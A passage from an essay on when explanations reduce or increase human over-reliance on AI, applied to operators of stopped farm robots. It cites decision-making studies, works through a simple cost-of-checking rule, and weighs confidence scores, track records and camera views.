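Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations help under some conditions. They treat over-reliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. When a task took a lot of effort to do unaided, people who were given explanations used them and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when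 a correct answer earned a larger bonus.

A simple rule, with invented numbers, shows how this could work for a stopped robot. Let w be the operator's estimate of the chance that the robot's message is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong message, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

w × q × L > c

Suppose a wrong restart would burn out a 200-euro motor, the operator thinks 10% of the robot's messages are wrong, and looking at the wheel would reveal 90% of those errors. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18 euros, so the operator should go if the walk costs 10 euros in time. If a fluent explanation makes the robot seem more competent and lowers the operator's estimate to 5%, checking seems worth only 9 euros and the operator stays put, although the robot is no more reliable. If the explanation instead comes with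 a live picture of the wheel that costs 1 euro in time to examine, checking is worthwhile at either estimate.

This explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. Highlighting words in a beer review saves little effort, because reading the review takes only seconds. The highlights may even discourage checking. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that begins with praise and ends with criticism. A reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop there. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both answers weakened this effect but did not improve overall accuracy. The maize robot's template message about the weeds did something similar by including the clear lidar scan.

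The operator's knowledge affects q. Bansal and colleagues found an exception with the book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone correctly judged the reviews that the AI got wrong, so its mistakes were easy to recognise, and seeing them may have taught people to rely on it less. A farmer could recognise that "fallen plant" is wrong when the picture shows a clear row, but probably could not judge whether a controller has failed. An explanation of that fault would contain little to reveal a wrong diagnosis.

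Checking has a greater downside under time pressure, because the other robots stand still while the operator checks one. By the rule, a supervisor with five robots should therefore accept more explanations unchecked than a farmer with one. The aircraft-icing simulation is roughly consistent with this, since pilots under time pressure did worse with an inaccurate display than with none. But an aircraft keeps flying while the pilot decides, whereas a field robot has usually stopped before its operator reads anything and can often wait for a proper check.

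The loss L also differs between the experiments and the farm. Bansal and colleagues paid online workers five cents for each review they judged correctly, plus a bonus for high accuracy. Farmers risk their own motor and crop, so they may check more carefully than these experiments suggest. A hired supervisor in another state bears less of the loss and might behave more like the online workers.

### Confidence, track record and a view of the row

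An explanation competes for the operator's attention with simpler signs of reliability, such as the AI's stated confidence. Bansal and colleagues' data show why it was hard for explanations to improve on stated confidence. They divided 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews into halves by the AI's confidence. In each set, the less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes, an error rate of 28%, compared with 4% in the more confident half. People could therefore use the confidence score to find likely errors, which explanations of the AI's answer often failed to help them do.

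The confidence score was useful partly because the researchers had corrected it. The AI's original scores were poorly calibrated, and those of field detectors may be too. Even a corrected score doesn't flag the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. On a farm, the score would help an operator decide whether to believe an alarm, but not which tools to bring.

A track record persuaded people in both the betting and the delivery experiments. It is also hard to fake if someone records what really happened. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, but a farmer who restarts a robot without looking may never find out whether the alarm was real. The app would have to ask the farmer, or record whether the robot got through the same spot afterwards. The track record should also be specific to the conditions, since PAAD's alarms were more reliable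 in ordinary rows than in weeds.

A direct view lets the operator check the robot's explanation instead of judging how convincing it sounds. In Nunoo's sprayer study, video of the booms helped people identify malfunctions, although the study did not compare video with an explanation. A camera also cannot show that a controller has failed, and leaves may block its view when the operator needs it. A reasonable design for a field robot would put the picture next to the stated cause and mark the part of the robot or the row that the operator should examine, but this design is untested.

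Farmers may also trust a message because another person has checked it. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a system in Ghana that drafts advice on crop problems for a government adviser to verify. In a survey of 36 smallholders, farmers strongly agreed that knowing an adviser had verified the draft increased their trust. The survey recorded what farmers said about their trust, and the system gives advice instead of driving a machine. A remote supervisor who looks at the camera view before calling a farmer might have a similar effect. But the farmer would then be relying on the supervisor's check, and a supervisor watching many tractors has good reason to keep it short.
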